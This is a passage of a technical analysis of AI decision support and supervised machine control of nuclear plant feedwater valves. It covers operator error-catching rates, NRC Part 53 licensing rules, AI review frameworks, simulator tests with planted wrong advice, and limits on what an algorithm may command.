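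That seems right for identifying failures, but it doesn't make the software's error rate and the operator's miss rate independent. The behavioural experiments suggest that an operator's miss rate depends on what he has learned to expect from the software. Suppose an upgrade cuts the share of wrong recommendations from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, and that operators who now rarely see a mistake miss 20 percent of them instead of 5. The probability of acting on wrong advice is 0.1 percent both before and after the upgrade, but engineers who analysed only the software would report a fourfold improvement. Analysts therefore need to estimate the miss rate from people who have worked with that particular software for some time, and estimate it again after each major upgrade.

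Bye also compares the accuracy that AI developers report, for example 94 percent correct answers, with the reliability that nuclear process control requires, where failure rates are around one in a million. The two figures measure different things, but they give a sense of how reliable the operator's check would have to be. To keep wrong actions to one per million recommendations when 6 percent of the advice is wrong, an operator could miss only about one error in 60,000. Even the more favourable of the NRC's 1982 assumptions for trained operators was one failure in 1,000 demands.

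Other safeguards have to provide the rest of the protection. With a 5 percent miss rate, the operator would act on wrong advice in 0.3 percent of cases. If each of these led to a demand on an automatic safety system that failed once in 10,000 demands, as the NRC also assumed in 1982, both layers would fail about three times in ten million recommendations. Without the operator's check, the figure would be 60 in ten million. The check therefore reduces failures by a factor of 20, compared with 10,000 for the automatic system.

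This calculation assumes that the two layers fail independently, which is doubtful where the control and protection systems share level instruments. It also counts only cases where both layers fail. An unnecessary trip is far more common, and the operator's check is the main defence against it. According to Bye, if conventional systems run in parallel with the AI, the safety claim may rest on them rather than on the AI. Fixed limits on what an algorithm may command serve the same purpose, and they matter most at Level 3.

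### How a reviewer would judge the system

Without an accepted failure probability for an AI adviser, a regulator has to judge it in other ways. The three regulators consider the case of an AI system that helps reactor operators make decisions. No standard specifically covers such a system, so they would reasonably expect the plant's owner to identify the nearest standards, such as those for control rooms, software safety and the classification of safety functions. The owner would then look for where these standards do not fit AI and reduce the remaining risk, possibly with conventional equipment.

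Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* that the requirements for AI depend on its use and on the risk category of the equipment it affects. They also noted that AI needs a digital platform, so it has to meet the existing requirements for instrumentation and control systems, although these do not mention AI.

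#### A trial review

*What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes how the NRC, Argonne and Sandia rehearsed such a review. The Argonne team wrote a mock application for PRO-AID, the physics-based diagnostic program, to monitor the system that purifies liquid sodium at an Argonne test facility. The Sandia team developed a framework and used it to evaluate the application.

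The evaluation had two steps. Reviewers first decided whether the application was complete enough to examine, by placing it on a four-level scale in five areas. The ends of the scale are:

| Area | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Unknown | High confidence, tested with the end user, with strong estimates of uncertainty |
| Bias and robustness | Not considered | Continuous testing |
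| Transparency | Black box | User has an accurate mental model |
| Safety and security | Unknown | High confidence in the system's integrity |
| Usability | None | Intuitive, and adapts to the user and task |

In the second step, Vilim and colleagues examined the same five areas in depth and asked how each affected the safety of the whole system. They warn that the most accurate model may not give the safest system. Under usability, they list misinterpretation and too much trust in AI as possible causes of unsafe decisions. The scale doesn't specify how often a user must catch a wrong diagnosis, so an application could score well without anyone knowing the value of *m*.

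The reviewers asked how accuracy changed with each input, what happened when a faulty sensor was removed, how the developers had set the detection threshold, and how anyone would know that the program needed recalibrating. They also asked how the developers chose the prior probabilities, the program's starting assumptions about how likely each fault is.

The feedwater example shows why priors are worth asking about. Suppose the readings fit a faulty flow instrument and a faulty level instrument equally well, and the developers have assumed that the flow instrument fails ten times as often. The program will give the flow fault a probability of about 91 percent (10 ÷ 11), even though the readings don't favor either fault. An operator who saw only the 91 percent would mistake the developers' assumption for evidence from the readings.

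Vilim and colleagues leave deriving the required accuracy from its effect on safety for future work. The simple model illustrates how this could work for a Level 2 adviser. If the plant can tolerate acting on wrong advice in 0.1 percent of cases, the software may be wrong 2 percent of the time when the operator's evidence is independent, but only 0.19 percent of the time (0.1 ÷ 0.525) at high dependence. A developer who cannot improve the software could therefore meet the target by giving operators better independent evidence.

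#### Scrutiny in proportion to risk

A full review of every monitoring tool would be wasteful, so the NRC has explored a risk-informed graded approach and issued a report on it in February 2026. *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (Iyengar, 2026) summarises the approach's four factors: how important the monitored equipment is to the plant's risk; whether the tool describes, diagnoses or predicts; what the tool's failure could lead to; and whether the technology is proven or novel.

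The approach covers tools that monitor the condition of equipment, but its factors are easy to apply to the feedwater adviser. Three of them favour close scrutiny, because the adviser makes a diagnosis, its failure could lead to an incorrect action, and its technology is new to control rooms. The fourth may favour less scrutiny, because the feedwater valve may not be safety-related. The factors alone do not determine how much a low score on one should offset high scores on the others, and none of them directly measures the quality of the human check. An applicant could argue that a good check makes an incorrect action less likely, but would need data to prove it.

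A supplier's accuracy figure may not provide those data. At the meeting where Iyengar spoke, the diagnostics company Metroscope advertised "90% reliability" for its diagnosis of steam cycles. This could mean that the software finds 90 percent of real faults or that 90 percent of its diagnoses are right. Only the second would give a value for *q*.

#### Choosing tests for a language model

If a language model explains the diagnosis, the reviewer also has to decide which of many possible tests are relevant. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) adapts GONUKE, an earlier framework that Idaho National Laboratory researchers use to choose human factors tests for control rooms. GONUKE is a grid of design project phases and types of evaluation, including verification, which compares a system with a standard, and validation, which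 measures how well real users perform with it.

GAINE applies the same idea to language models. It covers four phases, from preparing the data to monitoring the system in service, and adds benchmarking, a comparison with other models or earlier versions. Each cell contains an automatic check and a human one. For a model that explains feedwater diagnoses, some of the checks might be:

| Phase | Automatic check | Human check |
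|---|---|---|
| Data | Instrument names match the plant's current list | An engineer confirms that the procedures are up to date |
| Development | Answers agree with a stored set of correct ones | Operators rate sample explanations |
| Deployment | Each explanation cites only readings the diagnosis used | Crews work with the model on simulated faults |
| Monitoring | Software tracks errors after each update | Supervisors audit how crews use the advice |

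Boring and colleagues allow developers to skip checks that a low-risk use does not need. They have tried parts of the grid on MIRACLE, the Idaho tool for sorting condition reports, after adapting the tool to search the NRC's public documents. Searching those documents is much safer than advising on a live fault. GAINE helps a developer see that a type of test is missing, but it does not specify the test or a passing score. A developer could take a model through every cell and still not give the reviewer an estimate of how often users catch the model's mistakes.

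### A simulator test with planted errors

The most direct way to get that estimate is to give crews wrong recommendations in a simulator and count how many they accept. The NRC's programme for reviewing control room designs already includes integrated system validation, in which users operate the finished design in realistic scenarios. A conventional test might measure whether crews complete their tasks and how long they take, but if the adviser is right in every scenario, a crew that accepts every recommendation without checking it will do very well.

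Instructors should plant several kinds of error, because each one tests a different part of the check:

| Planted error | Evidence that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Adviser names the wrong instrument although all readings are sound | Any comparison of the level channels |
| One level channel sticks low and the adviser trusts it | The other two channels |
| Two level channels stick low together | The third channel and the valve position |
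| Diagnosis is right but the recommended action is wrong | The procedure |

Real events can supply further test cases. Austin Crook and Scott Nedrow of Curtiss-Wright, which offers condition monitoring, described one at the same NRC meeting. Their software showed that the oil in a bearing had become about 20 °F hotter than usual. The control system indicated that the oil pump was running, but it had stopped without an alarm. When staff started the other pump, the temperature fell. A crew that checked the alert only against the control screen would have rejected a correct warning, so a good test should include a correct warning that the screen wrongly contradicts.

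Some crews should face the same faults without the adviser. Their error rate gives a value for *k*, and a rearrangement of the THERP formula then gives the degree of dependence:

*a* = (*m* − *k*) ÷ (1 − *k*)

If crews misdiagnose 5 percent of the faults on their own and accept 24 percent of the planted errors, *a* is 20 percent. Yang and Park applied the same calculation to pairs of human actions, but here the first error is the software's and the experimenters know exactly when it occurs. Calculating *a* separately for each kind of planted error would show whether the dependence comes from shared instruments or from trust.

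Such a test needs many trials. Suppose 12 crews each receive five wrong recommendations and together accept three of the 60. The best estimate of *m* is 5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 14 percent. If 2 percent of recommendations are wrong, the probability of acting on a wrong one could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.28 percent. The true uncertainty is larger, because five trials with one crew provide less information than one trial with each of five crews.

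A realistic test also takes a long time. Each crew would need 250 scenarios for five wrong recommendations to make up only 2 percent of the total, which is about 83 hours at 20 minutes each. A test with 50 scenarios takes about 17 hours, which a plant could spread over regular training, but one recommendation in ten is then wrong. At that rate, crews will probably become more suspicious than they would be in the plant, so the test will tend to overstate how much safety the check adds.

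The plant and its regulator should agree on a passing score beforehand. If they can tolerate acting on wrong advice in 0.3 percent of cases and accept that 2 percent of advice is wrong, crews may miss at most 15 percent of the wrong advice. To be confident of this, they should require the top of the interval, not just the best estimate, to stay below 15 percent. Crews that accept three errors out of 60 would pass. Crews that accept four would fail, because the top of the interval would rise to about 16 percent.

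Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", that software could give operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them active. Planting errors in a live control room could easily backfire. If another 10 percent of recommendations were deliberately wrong, on top of the software's own 2 percent, an operator who still missed 5 percent of the errors would act on wrong advice six times as often. He would have to miss less than 1 percent of them to act on wrong advice no more often than before. The software could avoid this by withdrawing a planted recommendation as soon as he accepted it, before he touched the valve.

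## Supervised machine control and the case for it

At Level 3, nobody can reject a wrong action before it starts, so the protection that vetting gave at Level 2 has to come from limits on the software's commands, equipment that works without the software, and an operator who notices mistakes in time.

### A control loop with limits

Suppose the software controls the feedwater valve. Every second it reads the instruments, estimates the water level, chooses a valve position and sends a command to a limiter. The limiter enforces the operating envelope, a set of fixed limits on what the software may command. It passes on commands within the limits and trims or blocks any others. Whatever the software does, the reactor protection system still trips the reactor at its usual settings.

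The limiter is conventional equipment with a few simple rules. Engineers can test all of them before the plant starts, which they cannot do for every state of a neural network.

The earlier takeover example, in which a level instrument had failed low, shows how to choose a limit. The steam generator could take another 8,000 kg of water before the turbine tripped, and the supervisor needed 260 seconds to take over. The largest surplus flow that leaves him enough time is

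8,000 kg ÷ 260 seconds ≈ 31 kg per second

If the plan allows him another 60 seconds to recover from one mistake of his own, the limit falls to 25 kg per second.

A tight limit also slows down correct actions, and speed is the main technical reason for choosing Level 3. If the steam generator really has lost 6,000 kg of water, the software needs 240 seconds to replace it at 25 kg per second, compared with 120 seconds at 50.

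The limiter also depends on instruments. If it compares measured feedwater flow with steam flow, and the feedwater instrument reads 30 kg per second too low, the true surplus can reach 55 kg per second. The turbine then trips after about 145 seconds. A limit on valve position doesn't need this instrument, but it has to change with power, so the limiter needs a reliable power signal. For example, if the steam generator needs 500 kg per second at full power and 250 at half power, a valve position that supplies 525 is acceptable at full power but would trip the turbine in about 29 seconds at half power.

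An envelope cannot catch a wrong action that stays within its limits. If the software adds 10 kg per second too much water, it breaks no limit but still fills the steam generator in 800 seconds. The envelope gives the supervisor more time, but he still has to notice the error.

Designers also have to decide what takes over when the software stops. The ordinary controller is unsuitable in this fault because it is following the failed level instrument and adding 20 kg per second too much. A backup controller that uses the middle reading of the three level channels would avoid this, as long as only one channel has failed.

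| What must work | In the feedwater example | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument checks | Software ignores the level channel that disagrees with the other two | It adds water to a steam generator that is already too full |
| Recognition of unfamiliar conditions | Software hands over control when the readings fit no known fault | It acts on the nearest familiar diagnosis |
| Operating envelope | Limiter holds the surplus to 25 kg per second | One command can cause a trip in less than a minute |
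| Independent protection | Turbine and reactor trip at their set levels | A control mistake can develop into an accident |
| Alerts and takeover | Operator learns of large valve movements and can take the valve with one action | He learns of the mistake from the trip |

The Southwest Research Institute, which assessed the NRC's rules for AI in 2024, also stressed the need to detect unfamiliar conditions. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the institute wants fail-safe designs to identify anomalous outputs and inputs that differ greatly from the data used in development, and to stop errors from spreading. At Level 2 an operator does part of this work by comparing a recommendation with other instruments, but at Level 3 the equipment has to do it before each command takes effect.

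### Demonstrations and proposals

Researchers have tested parts of this control loop separately. The automation in the Halden and Idaho experiments ran simulated plants, AutoGraph operated simulated control screens, and PRO-AID diagnosed faults on a real sodium loop. None of these tests used a learning algorithm to control a working reactor.

The nearly autonomous control system of 2020 comes closer in design because it predicts the effect of an action before choosing it. Microreactor designs such as Westinghouse's eVinci count as proposals until a developer reports how the controls performed on a running reactor.

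Tests in different settings support different claims. A simulator can show that a controller handles the faults its programmers thought of. A test loop adds noisy instruments and valves that stick. A research reactor adds a real chain reaction, but it usually has no steam generator, so it would reveal little about feedwater control.

Operating experience is the best evidence, but it takes the longest to collect. By the rule of 3 ÷ *n*, a utility that wants to be 95 percent confident that a controller causes less than one unnecessary trip a year needs about three years of operation without one. Ten identical reactors could accumulate three years of operation in less than four months, but any hidden error in the controller would be present in all ten from the first day.

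### Part 53 and plants that do not rely on operators

American developers have had another route to a licence since 29 April 2026, when the NRC's Part 53 took effect. The eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) describes it as an optional framework for commercial plants of any technology. Applicants must explain how they divide the safety functions among people, automation, active and passive safety features, and the reactor's inherent characteristics. The eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* (2026) defines automation as any device or system that partially or fully accomplishes a function or task. This definition is broad enough to include a learned controller, which would be classed as autonomous under the NRC's 2023 plan.

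Part 53 has no autonomy levels. It divides plants into two classes by how far their safety depends on people. The eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026) sets five criteria for a plant that can control accidents without its operators:

- It meets the NRC's safety criteria without relying on human action to limit an accident.
- Its risk assessment gives acceptable results without such action.
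- The functions required for safety do not depend on it.
- Credible human errors cannot disable the safety features, and equipment failures do not credibly require anyone to operate them by hand.
- No important human action is needed to provide appropriate defence in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection.

Every other plant is an "interaction-dependent" facility and needs individually licensed operators and senior operators. The feedwater plant would probably be in this class if its safety analysis relied on the crew in any accident.

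The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) wanted the fifth criterion to include a time limit, such as 72 hours or seven days without operator action. The NRC (2026) refused in its response to public comments on Part 53. It wanted the analysis to show that the plant reaches a defined end state without human help, however long that takes. Under a 72-hour limit, a plant that needed operator action on the fourth day could still meet the criterion.

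The agency's position on software is less clear. Tom Gurdziel, a member of the public, suggested adding "digital software/controls" to the ways of meeting the fourth criterion. The NRC declined because it wanted highly robust mechanisms, such as inherent features or specially engineered protections. In reply to another comment, it left applicants free to meet the criteria through automation. The two answers are compatible if an applicant may use software but must prove it is as robust as the alternatives. An applicant for a self-reliant plant would struggle to prove this for a neural network on which the plant's safety depended. The applicant could more easily use the network to control the feedwater and rely on inherent features and conventional equipment for safety.

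#### Operators under a general licence

Self-reliant plants employ "generally licensed reactor operators", who don't apply to the NRC individually for a licence. The eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* (2026) grants one to anyone who holds a suitable job at the plant and observes the conditions. The plant must still train and examine these operators in an NRC-approved programme and report their names every year. The operators must be able to understand plant data, evaluate emergencies, shut the reactor down and dispatch staff.

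The staffing plan for a self-reliant plant must provide enough operators to monitor fuelled reactors continually and to keep someone responsible for the plant at all times.

The most important change for a feedwater valve is in the wording on equipment other than the controls. Section 50.54 requires a licensed person to consent to the use of such equipment. According to the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026), Part 53 requires only that a licensed person monitor plant conditions while the equipment is in use. If a display shows that the valve will open in 30 seconds unless the operator objects, his silence is weak evidence of the consent that Section 50.54 requires. Part 53 does not require his consent, as long as he is monitoring the plant.

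The rule is stricter for the controls themselves, such as control rods, which only a licensed person may manipulate. Part 53 does not settle whether an algorithm that chooses rod movements by itself is manipulating the controls or is just another automatic controller. Software also cannot authorise an emergency departure from the licence, which a senior operator or generally licensed operator must approve beforehand.

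#### Operating from a distance

Part 53 does not require operators to be on site. The proposed rule had required that operators of self-reliant plants be able to shut the reactor down from wherever they were. A commenter pointed out that operators at the other class of plant might also work off site, so the NRC extended the requirement to both classes.

NEI also asked for a way to run several remote plants from one control centre. The NRC replied that a person can hold a licence for comparable reactors at different sites if the same company holds the plant licences, and it changed "facility" to "facility or facilities" in the conditions for individual licences. But it refused to license people for a reactor design alone, because companies differ in their procedures, training and technical specifications. The new general licence is valid only at the facilities where the operator's employer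 has the operator working, although the law firm Pillsbury describes the new type of operator as someone who qualifies on a reactor design.

Even with the shutdown requirement, a remote operator who loses the communication link cannot see the valve move or stop it, and the plant is at Level 4 until the link returns. A cautious design would then move the plant to a safe state, or at least narrow the envelope.

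#### Automatic load following

In load following, a plant automatically changes its output in response to signals from outside, for example from the electricity grid. The law firm K&L Gates notes in *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) that § 50.54 does not currently allow this. Part 53 does, if at least one of the following can immediately refuse a demand that would threaten safe operation or that the equipment cannot meet:

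- an automatic protection system with more cautious settings than those the safety analysis relies on;
- an automated control system;
- a licensed operator.

The cautious protection settings work much like an operating envelope. For instance, the plant might stop accepting changes in demand when the steam generator level falls to 30 percent, well before the reactor trips at 21 percent. The level is hard to interpret during a change of power, so it makes sense to refuse new demands while the level channels disagree.

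The automated control system is a weaker safeguard if the same software also follows the demand. If that software has the wrong water level, it would probably also be wrong about whether to refuse a demand, and the paragraph on load following does not expressly require the two functions to be separate. During load following, the NRC also waives the rule that a licensed person must be monitoring whenever equipment that affects power moves, but the staffing rules for continual monitoring still apply.

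The main differences for a company considering Level 3 are:

| Matter | Part 50 | Part 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may manipulate the controls | Operators with individual licences | The same, or generally licensed operators at self-reliant plants |
| Other equipment that affects power | Licensed person must know and consent | Licensed person must be monitoring the plant |
| Staff on shift | Fixed minimum numbers | Plan that the NRC approves for each plant |
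| Automatic load following | Not allowed | Allowed if something can refuse unsafe demands |
| Emergency departure from the licence | Senior operator approves | Senior operator or generally licensed operator approves |

### Guidance for learned controllers

An applicant who is permitted to automate control must still prove that a learned controller is safe, and the NRC's regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations, may not show how to do so. The Southwest Research Institute found possible gaps of this kind in 71 of the guides.

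One category was "implied manual actions", where a guide may assume that a technician reads an instrument or an operator closes a valve even when there is no safety reason for a person to do it. Periodic testing and monitoring raised the same problem and affected the most guides. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the institute found that most of the regulations themselves require an action without specifying who completes it. The wording therefore often allows Level 3, but a reviewer has few criteria for judging it.

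Some of the gaps are specific to autonomous plants. Guides on control room air and radiation are meant to protect the people inside, but in a plant without a control room, the guides might need to cover protecting the equipment instead. The institute also found it unclear whether operators should still train on functions that AI performs, and whether AI systems should have switches for handing control back. For the feedwater supervisor, these two questions are linked, because a takeover switch is of little use to someone who no longer practises controlling the valve.

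The NRC working group that followed up the assessment preferred flexible documents to a new rule. These could be technical reports, interim guidance for staff, or one regulatory guide for all uses of AI. According to Dennis, the less desirable options included new rulemaking, revising the guides one by one, relying on general AI standards, and changing nothing. The group recommended starting with topics where companies already have definite plans, such as online monitoring, so guidance for Level 3 control may come later than guidance for diagnostic tools. Dennis notes that, in the meantime, applicants and reviewers both find it difficult to tell when an application is complete, and that early meetings between them have helped.

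Very small reactors may get another licensing route. In May 2026 the NRC published *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), a proposal known as Part 57. Developers cannot use it unless the NRC adopts it as a final rule.

### The case for letting the machine act

#### Staffing cost

The savings from Part 53 come from simpler licensing, so a self-reliant plant would get them even if its operators controlled it manually. The NRC estimated that a plant would save about $2 million by using generally licensed operators instead of individually licensed ones. NEI had doubted that the administrative burden would fall much. The NRC replied that the new operators need no licence applications, renewals or special medical examinations, and that their plants need no prior NRC approval for each examination.

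The larger saving would come from employing fewer people. Staffing one post around the clock takes at least 4.2 full-time jobs (168 hours a week ÷ 40), before leave and training. If one supervisor watched four reactors that would otherwise need a supervisor each, the company would save three posts, or about 12.6 jobs.

One supervisor can cover several reactors only if they rarely need him at the same time. With a surplus of 25 kg per second, the feedwater supervisor has 320 seconds to take over and needs 260. If the same software error occurred at four such plants at once, he could save only one from a trip, because dealing with two would take 520 seconds. Staffing plans for several reactors should therefore account for shared software failures as well as independent faults.

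#### Remote sites

Developers hope to put microreactors at sites such as isolated communities and mines, where a full crew would be expensive and hard to recruit. Supervised control suits these sites because the machine can act while the person supervising remotely is still reading the display. Pillsbury expects Part 53 to accommodate remote activities and smaller staffs.

One counterargument is that remoteness also delays help. If a valve sticks, a remote supervisor can diagnose the fault but may have nobody nearby to repair it. Level 3 is more attractive where the plant can wait safely for a technician. Whether it can do so depends more on the reactor than on the software.

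#### Passive safety

NEI supports the new class of operator, arguing that a plant that meets the criteria needs no operator action for safety and is not vulnerable to credible human errors. Having an operator review every feedwater command at such a plant would do more to protect the owner's income than to protect the public.

Michael Keller of Hybrid Power Technologies went further, complaining that the proposed rule was "fixated on reactor operators" and ignored how automated future plants would be. The NRC answered that what matters is whether the plant relies on the operator for safe operation, not how autonomous it is. This distinction is sound because a highly automated plant may still need a person to step in to keep it safe, while a simple reactor with manual controls may not.

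Another commenter imagined an unlicensed person choosing a "state" or "mode" for the reactor while the machine worked out how to reach it, which is close to a pure form of Level 3. The NRC thought this might be permissible if the person did not operate the controls and a licensed operator monitored any action that could affect reactivity.

#### Human error

People make mistakes under stress, as the crew did at Three Mile Island. In 1982 the NRC assumed that stressed operators would fail about 100 times as often as automatic safety controls, which seems to strongly favour the machine.

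However, they apply to equipment that follows fixed rules. They support automatic trips and emergency cooling, which plants already have, but give no failure rate for an algorithm that decides which of two instruments is wrong. An algorithm with a 2 percent error rate would do worse than the stressed operator, who was assumed to fail in 1 percent of demands. The argument from human error is strong only when someone has measured the machine's errors on the same task.

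### The case for keeping the check

#### Situations nobody planned for

In Part 53, the NRC kept a requirement for human knowledge even at plants that do not rely on operators for safety. Someone with engineering expertise must be available to the shift for situations that procedures and training do not cover. This person must know the plant and have either a degree in engineering or physical science or a professional engineer's licence.

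NEI argued that better training had made the degree unnecessary and that an expert could help remotely. The NRC accepted remote help but kept the degree requirement. It relied on a 1989 policy statement in which the Commission argued that a technical education can help people assess the cause of a novel event.

Nuclear engineer Romney Duffey asked in a public comment how anyone could decide how much backup is enough when risk assessments have limits and their lists of accidents are incomplete. The NRC replied that it would judge each application individually. That does not solve the problem he raised, because an event missing from the applicant's list will probably be missing from the reviewer's too.

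Unforeseen events are a good reason to keep knowledgeable people within reach, but a weaker reason to have someone vet every valve movement. An engineer who answers the telephone within ten minutes can help with a slow, puzzling fault but would be too late for one that trips the turbine in five. A reviewer who sees hundreds of correct commands in routine operation would also get little practice at recognising a strange one.

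#### Algorithms that nobody can fully verify

The Canadian, British and American regulators point out that no method yet gives a failure probability for an AI component. According to Dennis, the 2024 assessment also concluded that professional societies' AI standards do not readily address the gaps in the NRC's guidance. A person who checks the AI's evidence offers protection that does not depend on knowing how likely the AI is to fail.

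Bye would rest the safety claim on conventional systems instead. An envelope and an independent trip can then protect the plant even if the algorithm is wrong every time. This argument works where engineers can state in advance which commands are dangerous, but it is less convincing where the same command is right in one fault and wrong in another. For example, adding 20 kg of water per second may rescue one steam generator and overfill the next, and a fixed limit has to allow both. The reactor will still be safe if the trip works, but it will trip more often.

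#### Accountability

Keller, who wanted simpler operator rules, also wanted one person on each shift to direct all operations, with no activity involving the plant allowed without that person's explicit knowledge. The NRC rejected this as overly restrictive. New York State opposed the general licence and wanted operators covered by it to meet medical standards similar to those for other licensed operators. The NRC replied that these operators have minimal effect on safety and so warrant less oversight. But it rejected a proposal to let companies certify their own operators, because the Atomic Energy Act requires uniform conditions for licensing operators.

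At Level 2, a person has approved each action. At Level 3, the supervisor answers for a valve movement he may not have seen until it was half complete. The NRC can suspend his licence for misconduct, but it would be unfair to blame him for a command he had no time to stop, and the software has no licence to suspend. Responsibility then shifts towards the company that chose the envelope, tested the algorithm and decided how many plants he should watch.

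Supporters of Level 3 can reply that clearly assigning these duties and keeping a complete log gives better accountability than repeated clicks on an accept button. That seems right if the log records which readings the software used and what the supervisor could see at the time. The accountability argument requires a responsible person for each decision about the system, but not necessarily separate approval of each valve movement.

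### Reactors that can tolerate mistakes

The case for human vetting is weaker for a low-consequence reactor. If no feedwater command can lead to a harmful release, vetting mainly prevents outages, and the reactor's owner can compare its cost with the cost of those outages.

Suppose the software takes 200 significant actions a year, 2 percent of them are wrong, and each wrong one causes an outage costing $300,000. A reviewer who stops 95 percent of the errors prevents 3.8 outages a year, saving $1.14 million. If review requires one extra post around the clock, filled by 4.2 employees at $200,000 each, it costs $840,000 and is worthwhile. If only 0.2 percent of actions are wrong, review prevents just $114,000 in losses and the owner would do better without it. These figures are invented, and they leave out the cost of correct actions that the reviewer delays, which would make review less worthwhile.

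The comparison is valid only if the reactor can tolerate the software's mistakes, and the criteria for a self-reliant plant do not quite establish that. The fourth criterion requires safety features that survive credible *human* errors. An algorithm can make errors that no person would, such as moving a valve thousands of times a day or giving several wrong commands at once. The applicant should therefore show that the safety features survive any combination of commands the envelope allows, without assuming that the software's commands will be sensible. If the features do survive, the applicant can show that the public is safe without knowing the algorithm's error rate.

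Part 53 also requires the company to ensure that the design continues to meet the criteria. A software update that gave the algorithm access to one more valve could undermine the original analysis, even if it made the algorithm more accurate.

The case for supervised machine control is weaker at a large reactor whose safety analysis relies on its crew. Engineers could still let software control the feedwater within a narrow envelope, since a wrong command should end in a trip. But the crew would then have to handle whatever followed the trip, perhaps after months of not controlling the steam generator themselves. A low-consequence reactor avoids this problem because its safety does not depend on the crew's response.
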